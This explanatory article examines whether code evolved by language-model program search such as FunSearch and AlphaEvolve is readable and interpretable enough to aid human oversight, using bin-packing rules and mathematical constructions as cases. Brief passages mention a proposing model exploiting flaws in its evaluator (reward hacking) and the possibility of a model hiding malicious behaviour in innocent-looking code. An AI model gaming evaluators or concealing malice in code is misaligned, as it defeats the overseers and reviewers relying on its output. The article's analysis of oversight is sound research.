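# Program search with language models (FunSearch, AlphaEvolve): does readable code make AI easier to oversee?

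## How a language model and an evaluator search for programs

In program search, a large language model proposes programs and a separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs and scores each one. High-scoring programs go back to the model as examples, the model writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats hundreds or even millions of times. Google DeepMind built the two systems that made the method well known, FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three values along each of its n dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues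 (2025) used the newer system to find a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

Such a search produces source code. Anyone who knows the programming language can follow a program, whereas nobody can read as instructions the millions or billions of numerical weights in which a neural network stores its skill. Program search therefore lets people test the hope that they can oversee an AI system by reading the code it produces.

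### The argument for AI built out of code

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) argued that deep learning leaves developers with black boxes, and they doubted that attempts to interpret a network after training would succeed. They proposed building AI systems as plain code instead, with a language model writing each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that reviewers can test and reject before it enters the codebase. Their best precedent was the chess engine Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points in years when it used no deep learning, while its code stayed about the same length. Their own prototype is weaker evidence, because it recognised flowers with 76% accuracy, against 92% for a conventional network, and still consisted of small neural networks, joined according to an explicit scheme of petals, disks and flower heads.

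The physicist Max Tegmark has made a similar proposal based on formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called for AI that provably satisfies human-specified requirements. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggested that developers not deploy their most powerful networks and instead have them write verified software. A person writes a formal specification, the AI writes the code and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. He reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark grants that the code and the proof may both be too long for anyone to read. Unlike Segerie and Gédéon's scheme, which needs reviewers who understand what they are reviewing, his depends on a correct specification.

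The developers of program search have made narrower claims. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that programs tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions. For one problem related to cap sets, the raw solution is a list of more than 200,000 vectors, and the program that generates it takes a few lines. That is an easy comparison to win. A harder one comes from Google's data centres, where AlphaEvolve produced a rule for ranking the machines that could take a waiting job:

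score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processor capacity the job requires divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same fraction for memory. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal fractions of the free processor capacity and memory. This makes a machine less likely to run out of one while much of the other is unused. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google preferred the code to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug and predict.

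An obvious objection to all these proposals is that they still rely on a neural network, which now writes the program instead of doing the task itself. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that only deep learning can currently produce a coding model strong enough for their plan. They cannot guarantee that such a model is safe, and they would confine it and audit what it writes. They also concede that the code might be huge, so human auditors would need help from other AI systems, and their working hypothesis is that deep deception by the model can be ignored. A commenter on their post was less willing to assume this and cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The commenter inferred that a reviewer who wants to catch every piece of malice has to be able to catch every bug.

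### The loop, step by step

A user first supplies a seed program and an evaluator. The seed can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The user marks the parts of the seed that the model may rewrite. In AlphaEvolve, the editable code sits between a pair of comment lines, labelled EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, and everything outside stays fixed. FunSearch usually let the model write less of the program. The user wrote a skeleton, such as a procedure that repeatedly adds the highest-ranked point that breaks no rule, and the model wrote only the function that ranks the points.

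The system then assembles a prompt. FunSearch drew two earlier programs from the population, its store of candidates. It put the lower-scoring program first and ended the prompt with the header of a third function, which the model had to complete. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain more: instructions, several past programs with their scores, the program to be improved, and sometimes research papers on the problem. The model usually responds with edits, each giving an exact section of the old code and its replacement. The system applies these edits to produce a new candidate.

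Next, the candidate runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from faulty code, and the evaluator gives the result one or more scores, where higher is always better. In Google Cloud's beginners' exercise for AlphaEvolve, the task is to place 26 circles in a square, and the score is the sum of their radii. A candidate whose circles overlap scores minus infinity and gets a message describing the fault, which is used in later proposals.

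FunSearch discarded candidates that crashed, ran out of time or memory, or produced invalid output, and stored the rest. Its rule for choosing the next examples had several layers. It split the population into separate "islands", so that one early success could not take over the whole search, and every four hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each from the best program of a surviving island. Within an island it grouped programs that had identical scores on all the test inputs, and picked group i with probability

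P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature; the lower T is, the more the choice concentrates on the top groups. From the chosen group it then drew a program at random, favouring short ones. This last preference matters for oversight, since it pushes the search towards code that people can read. AlphaEvolve's database also uses islands, combined with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds. If users want simple programs, they can have a language model grade simplicity and add the grade to the scores.

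As an example of the loop, suppose a user wants a rule for packing valuables into a case that holds 10 kilograms, and tests it on five items.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 28 |
| D | 3 | 21 |
| E | 3 | 18 |

The fixed code ranks the items with a function called priority, then goes down the ranking and packs whatever still fits. Only priority can change. The evaluator scores the program by adding up the value of the items in the case. In the seed program, priority returns zero for every item, so the code takes the items in list order. It packs A, skips B because there is no room, and packs C, for a score of 38.

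In the first round the prompt contains the seed and its score, and the model makes two proposals. One refers to a variable that does not exist, so it crashes and the system discards it. The other ranks items by value. It packs B, after which nothing else fits, and scores 40. The second prompt shows the seed and the value rule with their scores, 38 and 40. The model now proposes ranking by value divided by weight. C and D come first at 7 per kilogram, followed by E at 6. Together the three weigh exactly 10 kilograms and score 67. The new rule enters the population without any explanation of why dividing by weight helps, and it will probably appear in the next prompt.

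The proposing model's weights normally stay fixed during a search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model already trained on code, without training it further on their problems. As the search runs, it builds up a population of programs, which changes the model's prompts. When Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's models the same initial program every time instead of drawing on the population, results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. One exception to the fixed weights, which Novikov and colleagues cite, is work by Surina and colleagues, who keep training the proposing model by reinforcement learning during the search.

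### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems point by point.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Editable code | one function | a whole file |
| Length of that code | 10 to 20 lines at most | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
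| Model samples per search | millions | thousands are enough |
| Proposing model | small; larger ones brought no benefit | frontier models, which do bring a benefit |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | detailed context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

Most of these changes made the system more useful, and some made its output harder to understand. A reader can hold a 15-line ranking function in mind, but the program behind AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication results is much harder to follow. The search rewrote the optimiser, the starting values, the loss function and the range of settings to try over 15 successive mutations. It also added several kinds of random noise, along with penalties that rise and fall on a schedule. Each line is ordinary numerical code with a comment beside it, but finding out which additions matter would take experiments.

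The fall in the number of samples, however, makes the search easier to inspect. FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from a fast model, far too many for a person to look through. A search of a few thousand is at least small enough for a person to spot-check, although each candidate is longer.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

A user can also choose what kind of program to search for. If the goal is a construction, meaning an object such as a graph or a set of points, the simplest approach is to evolve a program that outputs it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work better than searching among the objects directly. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing one edge of a graph, but many elegant graphs can be described in short code, while the many mediocre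 graphs on which an ordinary search gets stuck may have no short description. A search among programs therefore favours simple structure and can succeed with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

But when scoring takes very little compute, an ordinary search can do better simply by trying more candidates. For such problems, Georgiev and colleagues use "search mode", in which the programs being evolved are themselves search procedures. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good construction, and is scored on the best one it finds. A single model call can therefore lead to a search through millions of constructions. Each new program also starts from the best construction so far, so early programs tend to make large changes and later ones small refinements. The final construction is often the result of many programs run in sequence, so someone who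 reads only the last program will learn how the construction was refined but little about where it came from.

In generalizer mode, the goal is one program that gives good constructions at every problem size, and the evaluator scores each program across a range of sizes. In the packing example, a search-mode program might use its 100 seconds to swap items in and out of one particular case, while a generalizer-mode program would apply a rule like "value divided by weight".

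How much a reader can learn from AlphaEvolve's code depends on the mode, so the claim that it writes readable code is too broad to judge. Georgiev and colleagues say that search-mode programs are not easy to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the constructions. Search mode was their standard choice when they wanted good constructions and did not care about interpretability or generality, so users who want the best score often have reason to pick the less readable mode. Generalizer mode is harder to make work, but it produced some of the results they found most exciting. In one of these, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about Kakeya sets over finite fields, Google's Deep Think system derived a proof that the construction works, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that the proof assistant Lean can check.

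### The tools in late 2026

Program search is now available outside research groups. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced AlphaEvolve's general availability on July 9, 2026, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Google supplies the models, the population database and the prompts. Customers supply the seed program and the evaluator, and run the evaluator on machines they choose. Customers are therefore responsible for the score, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may exploit flaws in an evaluator, a problem known as evaluator gaming.

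According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, one experiment can generate up to 100,000 programs, and the code should stay under 4,000 to 5,000 lines for the models to work well. That limit is more than 200 times the length of FunSearch's programs. The database keeps every candidate's source code, scores and parentage, and an automatically written summary of each change, so an overseer can consult far more than the winning program. Google also advises customers to limit each candidate's run to 30 minutes at most and to scan Python code for functions such as eval and exec, which can run code that the scan would miss.

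The language model that proposes programs changes often. Customers who do not choose a model get the default, which changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash on June 30, 2026, to 3.8 Flash on September 29, and to a Gemini 4 model on October 26. Each experiment keeps the model it started with, but two experiments started a month apart may use different models even if the customer changed nothing.

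Several open-source systems follow the same design, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and read files over many steps, have begun to take over parts of the work. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe an add-on that lets agents such as Claude Code operate AlphaEvolve. Agents are also starting to propose candidates. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes how teams of agents, combined with formal verification, can improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. An agent can try things out before it submits a candidate, so the population database may have no record of part of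 the search.

### What an overseer might want to understand

Writers on program search use "interpretable" loosely. For example, Romera-Paredes and colleagues apply it to programs that are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. The word can refer to three properties that need separate names.

Code is **readable** if a competent person can follow its individual steps. A program is **interpretable** if a person who has studied it can correctly predict what it will do and explain why it works well. An output is **checkable** if someone can confirm that it is correct without understanding how it was found.

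The packing rule has all three. Anyone can follow its division. A person who thinks about the rule can see that it works because weight is limited and the rule picks the items with the most value per kilogram. They can also predict where it will fail. Offered a 1-kilogram item worth 8 and a 10-kilogram item worth 50, the rule packs the small item and then has no room for the large one. Adding up the weights and values of C, D and E confirms that they fit and are worth 67, and trying all 32 possible selections confirms that none is worth more.

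In larger cases, a program can have one of these properties without the others. Each line of a search-mode program can be readable even when nobody can explain why the program succeeds. Tegmark's verified software could be checked without anyone reading it, but only against its specification.

There is also more than one thing to understand, and the construction is often the easiest. A short test can confirm that no three of 512 points lie on a line, and the result then holds however it was found. Understanding the program matters most when people use it, as Google did with its scheduling rule, because it will then run on inputs that nobody has scored it on.

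Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the course of the search itself in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They collected the complete records of 121 runs of four systems, containing 10,672 distinct programs. They point out that a high score can come from a new algorithm, from retuning an old one, from recombining ideas the model already had, or from overfitting to the evaluator, and that one cannot tell which from the score alone. The line of descent from the seed to the best program was short, with a median of six steps in mathematical tasks and four in programming contests, so a person could read all of it. But most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program, and about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

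The winning programs are filtered evidence about the language model that proposed them. An overseer who reads only these programs sees the proposals that scored best on one task under one evaluator. They are a poor sample of what the model proposed during the search, and a worse one of what it would propose for a different task.

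## Bin-packing rules read line by line

The best evidence on whether readable programs are also interpretable comes from bin packing, one of the problems Google DeepMind used to demonstrate FunSearch. In *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) read three evolved packing rules line by line and tried to explain why each one works. Both researchers study scheduling, where bin packing is a standard problem, so few readers would be better placed to understand the code.

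### The packing problem

Bin packing means fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must be packed before the next one appears. A computing centre faces this problem when it assigns jobs to machines as the jobs arrive.

Practitioners mostly use one of two simple rules. BestFit puts the item into the fullest bin that still has room. FirstFit puts it into the earliest-opened bin that has room. A less successful rule, WorstFit, picks the emptiest bin already in use. All three open a new bin only when the item fits nowhere else.

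As in the 10-kilogram case example, the search changes only a priority function. Here the function takes the item's size and the space left in each bin, including empty bins, and gives each bin a score. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if there is a tie. The search started from BestFit, which amounts to scoring a bin higher the less space it has left. But a priority function can also give an empty bin the top score while a bin in use still has room for the item, which none of the standard rules does.

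### c12, a rule that experts can explain

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rule c12 (named for its figure number in their supplement) on 20 sequences of 120 items. Item sizes were drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin held 150. c12 scores each bin using only the gap, the space that would remain after the item went in.

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
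| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An item takes up at most 100, so an empty bin always has a gap of at least 50 and a score of 0.99. Since an empty bin is always available, c12 never uses a bin with a gap of 8 to 21, and the differences between the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez therefore cut the original code's eleven branches to three. If some bin would have a gap of 7 or less, their simplified rule picks the tightest fit, as BestFit does. Otherwise it picks the first bin with a gap of more than 21.

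Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two bins in use have 45 and 55 left and the next bin is empty, with 150 left. The item would leave gaps of 5, 15 and 110, and the bins' scores are 2, 0.97 and 0.99. Both c12 and BestFit put the item into the bin with 45 left. Without that bin, c12 would open the new one, because 0.99 is higher than 0.97, whereas BestFit would use the bin with 55 left.

That gap can't be filled, because no item is smaller than 20. By opening a new bin, c12 keeps the 55 units free for a more suitable item. An item of 48 to 55 would fill them almost completely, and one of 20 to 33 would leave enough room for another item. If sizes are whole numbers, about 27% of arriving items fall into one of these two ranges, so the wait is usually short. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the core of this explanation in 2023. They noticed that BestFit leaves gaps of 18 or 19 that no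 item can fill, and that several of their evolved rules avoid such gaps by accepting either a very tight fit or a loose one.

Waiting for the right item can waste space, because a half-empty bin still counts as a bin if that item never comes. The bins left unfilled at the end are a small share of the total in a long sequence, but they can outweigh the savings in a short one. The two researchers found that c12 typically needs about 2% fewer bins than BestFit, but more when there are fewer than about 90 items. In the original results from Romera-Paredes and colleagues, c12's advantage was also smaller with fewer items. With 120 items, c12 exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins by 5.30%, compared with 5.81% for BestFit. With 1,000 items, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%.

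So c12 is interpretable as well as readable, and a person who has studied it can say when its advantage will disappear. Herrmann and Pallez suggest adapting it to other ranges of item sizes by replacing the thresholds 7 and 21 with x/3 and x + 1, where x is the size of the smallest item.

### c14, a rule whose threshold is not in its code

The rule c14 is shorter than c12 but much harder to understand. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved it on five sequences of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that resembles the mix of job sizes in many real scheduling problems. Most items had sizes around 40, and each bin held 100. In a test with 100,000 such items, c14 used only 0.03% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.79% more for BestFit.

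The whole rule is three lines of arithmetic. For an item of size s and a bin with b left, the first line computes

f(b) = (b − m)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where m is the most space left in any bin, which is 100 as long as one is empty. The second line makes this value negative for every bin with more room than the item needs, so only a bin that the item would fill exactly keeps a positive value. The third line subtracts from each bin's value the value of the bin before it in the list.

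Anyone who can follow a formula can follow these steps. The trouble is that the third line makes a bin's score depend on how full its neighbour is, although nothing in the packing problem makes neighbours relevant. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and the list contains a bin with 70 left, then one with 90 left, then empty bins. The bin with 70 left scores −25.64, the bin with 90 left scores 17.95, the first empty bin scores 1.28 and the other empty bins score 0, so the item goes into the bin with 90 left. If the two bins in use were in the opposite order, the one with 90 left would score −7.69, the one with 70 left −17.95 and the first empty bin 19.23, so c14 would open a new bin for the same item.

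Herrmann and Pallez could work out from the formula that a bin tends to score highly when it is nearly empty and the bin before it is nearly full. This suggested a resemblance to WorstFit. They got no further by reading the code, so they ran experiments comparing c14's choices with WorstFit's, item by item, over 50,000 items. When both rules chose a bin already in use, they mostly chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin where WorstFit would have used an existing one.

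They then looked at those disagreements and recorded the gap that WorstFit would have left, which was usually below about 20. From this they pieced together an approximate description of c14: it puts the item in a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one; otherwise in the emptiest bin already in use, if the gap left would be more than 21; otherwise in a new bin. The number 21 isn't in the code, whose only constants are a minus sign and the powers 2 and 3. Even with the threshold, c14's actual choices differ noticeably from this description.

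The two researchers said they would have run the same experiments on a black box. That seems nearly right. Reading the formula did point them towards WorstFit, but with a black box they could have tried each standard rule in turn. They also ran more experiments than their account suggests, since they described only the ones that proved useful.

The code does allow one useful prediction that they did not make. The first term of f is a size, the second a pure number, and the third the inverse of a size, so their relative weight depends on the unit of measurement. Dividing every size in the first example by ten gives an item of size 4 and bins with 7, 9 and 10 left. The problem is the same, but c14 now opens a new bin. A careful reader could find this fault in the formula and refuse to use c14 at any scale other than the one on which it evolved, without knowing why it works there.

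A third rule comes from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later system in which the language model writes down each idea in words along with the code. Its best packing rule also evolved on Weibull sizes. It gives a bin the score

b/((e^(b−s) + 0.7)·e^(b−s)) + (1 − (b−s)/b)·√(b−s)

and adds 0.5 if b is more than 4s. Neighbouring bins play no part, which makes the rule less opaque than c14, but the two researchers still found it hard to explain, especially the extra 0.5. It can apply only to items smaller than 25. A comment in the published code describes this adjustment as a penalty on large bins. In fact it raises their score, and the highest score wins, so a reviewer who relied on the comment would get that part of the rule backwards.

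### Two thresholds instead

Once they had an approximate description of each rule, Herrmann and Pallez noticed that all three follow the same pattern, which they wrote as a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If some bin would have a gap of at most a, choose the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins with a gap of more than b, and choose among them by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

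They then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best pair for each distribution. On c12's distribution, the FirstFit version with a = 5 and b = 24 used on average 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than BestFit. On c14's distribution, the WorstFit version with a = 1 and b = 21 beat c14 by 0.12%, the EoH rule by 0.15% and BestFit by 3.39%. Many nearby pairs did about as well. The margins over c14 and EoH are too small to matter in practice, but they show that the obscure formulas performed no better than the threshold rules.

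The evaluator would have given the two-threshold rule a slightly higher score than FunSearch's rules, so the scoring did not favor obscure code. The search never produced that rule. Herrmann and Pallez estimate that FunSearch called its language model about 10,000 times to find its packing rules, and they asked whether two nested loops over a and b could replace the evolutionary search. Their own tuning takes a few minutes on a laptop, but someone first has to know that these are the two numbers worth tuning.

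The replacement is easy to reason about, including where it will fail. Suppose bins hold 100, the thresholds are 1 and 21, and every item has size 20. Five items would fit in a bin, but the rule puts in three and then opens a new bin, because a fourth item would leave a gap of 20. It needs two-thirds more bins than necessary. Anyone can work this out by hand from the rule, whereas the quickest way to find such a case for c14 is to run the program.

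The two researchers conceded that they knew from the start that something better than BestFit existed, which may have helped them find it. They regard this as a head start in the search rather than an insight from the evolved programs. They undersell FunSearch a little, because learning that a rule in everyday use can be improved by 3% is valuable. But a neural network that packed equally well would have taught them the same thing, so this head start does not support the case for readable code.

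### What happens on other inputs

All of these rules had performed well on the kind of data they evolved on. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Item sizes varied widely across the datasets, and bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. For each rule, they computed the average excess, which is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded the total item size divided by the bin capacity.

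BestFit came first, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and c12 came second. c14 came last on all 12 datasets, with an average excess of 113.21%, and matched the best result on only one of the 6,064 problems. The EoH rule didn't have the best average on any dataset.

The code partly explains why c12 generalizes so well. When a bin holds 10,000, almost every gap is larger than 21, and c12 gives all such gaps the same score. It therefore behaves almost exactly like FirstFit, which Sim and colleagues class as a generalist. Someone who understood c12 could have predicted this before running a test.

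c14's collapse is harder to account for. In very large bins the first term of its formula swamps the other two, and this probably did some of the damage. But c14 also came last on a dataset where the bins hold 100 and the sizes follow a Weibull distribution with different parameters. On data of the kind it evolved on, Sim and colleagues confirmed that it is excellent: with 10,000 items, its excess was 0.37%, against 4.00% for BestFit. Nobody who read its three lines could have said how quickly that performance would vanish.

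For the rules with many possible settings, a standard tuning program ran 5,000 evaluations to look for better constants, using data like that used in the original searches. Over the whole benchmark, tuning improved c14 by less than 1% and made c12 slightly worse, so a few badly chosen constants were not the problem.

Sim and colleagues also evolved problems instead of rules. For each rule, they collected 100 problems that it solved better than all the others did, except for the weakest hand-designed rule, which keeps only one bin in use at a time. They found none for that rule. On the 800 problems where another rule did best, c14 came within 10% of the best rule's bin count only 6% of the time, while BestFit, FirstFit and c12 always did. These problems somewhat favor c12, because their item sizes came from the same range as its training data.

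None of this contradicts the original measurements. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues said that their rule generalizes, they meant that a rule evolved on 120 items keeps its lead on 1,000. Their supplement explains that they planned for this by excluding functions that used the number of bins. They did not test other distributions of sizes. Their evaluator rewarded performance on one distribution, so the search produced rules for that distribution. An engineer who wanted to use c14 on different data would have learned far more by testing it for an afternoon than by reading the code.

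BestFit is a general-purpose rule, so a specialized rule that beats it on one distribution would not necessarily beat a rule that experts designed for that distribution. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, could not determine whether BestFit and FirstFit were the state of the art. Herrmann and Pallez's literature search found no earlier work on these distributions.

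### The claim of interpretability

The comparison with lists of numbers, on which Romera-Paredes and colleagues based their claim, makes little sense for bin packing, because a packing rule has to handle items nobody has seen yet, and no list could do that. The natural alternative to code is a neural network. Here they argue, more practically, that ordinary code is easier to deploy and that verifying whether a network meets its specification is notoriously hard. In a later keynote, *FunSearch*, Romera-Paredes (2024) made the broader claim that a program is interpretable, and faster and safer to run than a black-box network.

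Herrmann and Pallez applied a stricter test, asking whether a person who looked at a rule could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. In the slides for their July 2025 talk, they called the evolved rules "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable" and said that interpreting them takes human expertise. They later became more critical, concluding that a person could not have made this prediction for either c14 or the EoH rule, and that only c12 was fairly easy to interpret.

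Plenty of programs by human experts would fail this demanding test too, but it is the right one for an overseer who has to decide whether to trust a rule on new inputs. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from two readers and three rules for one problem. But conditions favoured the readers, because the programs were tiny and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had tidied them before publication by deleting unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. Programs straight out of a search are harder to read, and AlphaEvolve's can be far longer.

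Publishing readable code does not guarantee that anyone studies it. By mid-2025, Herrmann and Pallez had counted 485 papers that cite the FunSearch paper, of which 45 mention bin packing. About ten of those propose a new evolved rule and compare it with FunSearch's, five print the best rule they found, and one examines the original conclusions critically. The later systems mostly competed with c14 on the same Weibull distribution, and none built on an idea from c14. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues made better use of a different kind of FunSearch output. In *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026), they used FunSearch to generate inputs on which standard rules, including bin-packing rules, perform badly, then refined these inputs by hand to obtain new results.

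The FunSearch team does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism. In a June 2026 talk, *FunSearch*, team member Fawzi (2026) still presented "actionable interpretability" as a strength of the method, but his example came from the cap set problem. He listed bin packing as a further application without mentioning the criticism.

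## Mathematical constructions and behavioural models that taught people something

The cap set problem is a better argument for readable code than bin packing, although its best-known result is not the strongest part of that argument. A cap set is a set of points, written as vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, in which no three lie on a line. This means that no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3 in every coordinate. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four points, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the record of 496, but only four of 140 runs found one that large.

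The winning program ranks a vector partly by whether entries at equal distances from its two ends match. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this mirror pattern to simplify the program by hand into an explicit description of the set. The set shares some features with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg had been on the FunSearch team, but he, Libedinsky and colleagues write in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) that they still cannot say why this cap set is so large, and that there may be no reason to find.

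### A symmetry that narrowed the search

Reading the code paid off on a related problem. Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets can grow. If the largest one in n dimensions has cₙ points, the capacity C is the supremum of cₙ^(1/n), so that the largest cap sets grow roughly like Cⁿ. Lower bounds on C come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2 that meet two conditions:

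- Every vector has exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions.
- For any three vectors, some coordinate has the values 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order.

The first condition limits the number of vectors to the number of ways to choose w positions out of n. A set that reaches this limit is called full-size.

FunSearch found a full-size set for n = 12 and w = 7, with 792 vectors. When the team read the program, they saw that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). They then confirmed that rotating the entries within any of these triples leaves the whole set unchanged.

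They then searched only for sets with this symmetry. The 27 possible triples fall into 11 classes under rotation; 0, 0, 1, for example, is in the same class as 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The 531,441 vectors of length 12 therefore fall into 11⁴ = 14,641 classes, and the search only has to determine whether to include each class. This smaller search allowed FunSearch to handle longer vectors.

| Result | Lower bound on C |
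|---|---|
| Best before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| Full-size set, n = 12, w = 7 | 2.2184 |
| Full-size symmetric set, n = 15, w = 10 | 2.2195 |
| Partial symmetric set, n = 24, w = 17 | 2.2202 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came after people read the code. Fawzi's slides give a slightly larger overall gain because they start from a 2002 bound of 2.217. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved.

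The symmetry belongs to the set as well as to the program, so a mathematician with the 792 vectors and some computer algebra could have found it without seeing any code. But the team learned from the program which rotations to test. The symmetry was probably visible there because FunSearch favours short programs, and a program that treats coordinates alike is shorter than one that treats each separately. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the search tended towards symmetric sets even though such sets are rare.

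### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team took a day or two for each. The team used generalizer mode for the problems about Kakeya and Nikodym sets, which show how much of what people learned came from the code.

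A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The points here have coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and all arithmetic is modulo p. The evaluator averaged the sets' sizes over many large primes.

In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and has at most

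p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, plus an unspecified term that could grow in proportion to p, so the gain is small. But the program amounts to a short formula built from the squares modulo p, which anyone who knows some number theory can write down and study.

The team had too many promising constructions to verify by hand, so they did not rely on studying the program. They asked Deep Think for a formula for the size of each set, with a proof, and compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof. When they wanted certainty, they had AlphaProof formalise the argument in Lean, so that nobody needed to understand the program. This worked only for elementary proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library.

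These checks did not work in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a construction, and Deep Think's proof connected its size to elliptic curves, a family of curves central to number theory. The connection explains why the formula has an error term that grows like p^(3/2). It also made the proof too hard for AlphaProof and left no exact size to compare with the computed ones. The mathematicians had to check the argument themselves, as they did in five dimensions. When they examined the four-dimensional set, they found that it was largely a known one. After a change of variables, it matched a published construction everywhere outside a three-dimensional subspace, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

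People had to do more of the work on Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is again to make the set small, which means leaving out as many points as possible. In three dimensions, a simple random construction leaves out about 2p² log p of the p³ points. AlphaEvolve's first promising construction used complicated surfaces of high degree, and Deep Think had trouble analysing it. The team simplified it by hand, using surfaces of lower degree and relying more on probability, and found a better construction that leaves out about 2.44p² log p points. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, credits AlphaEvolve and Deep Think with inspiring the initial ideas and describes the final proofs as entirely human.

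The program that taught the most here was one the mathematicians found too complicated and replaced. They could replace it because they wanted a theorem, and a theorem about a simpler set served them better. An engineer who has to run the evolved program can replace it only if a simpler version performs as well.

People also supplied knowledge to AlphaEvolve. In a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, it at first produced sets well short of the best known. The team then reran the experiment, adding to the prompt only the size that a better construction could achieve. AlphaEvolve's results improved at once and eventually matched that size to leading order, in several different ways.

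Georgiev and colleagues found that giving the system less information helped it produce programs that people could interpret and that worked across many problem sizes. They showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. The FunSearch team had similarly kept the number of bins out of their packing rules.

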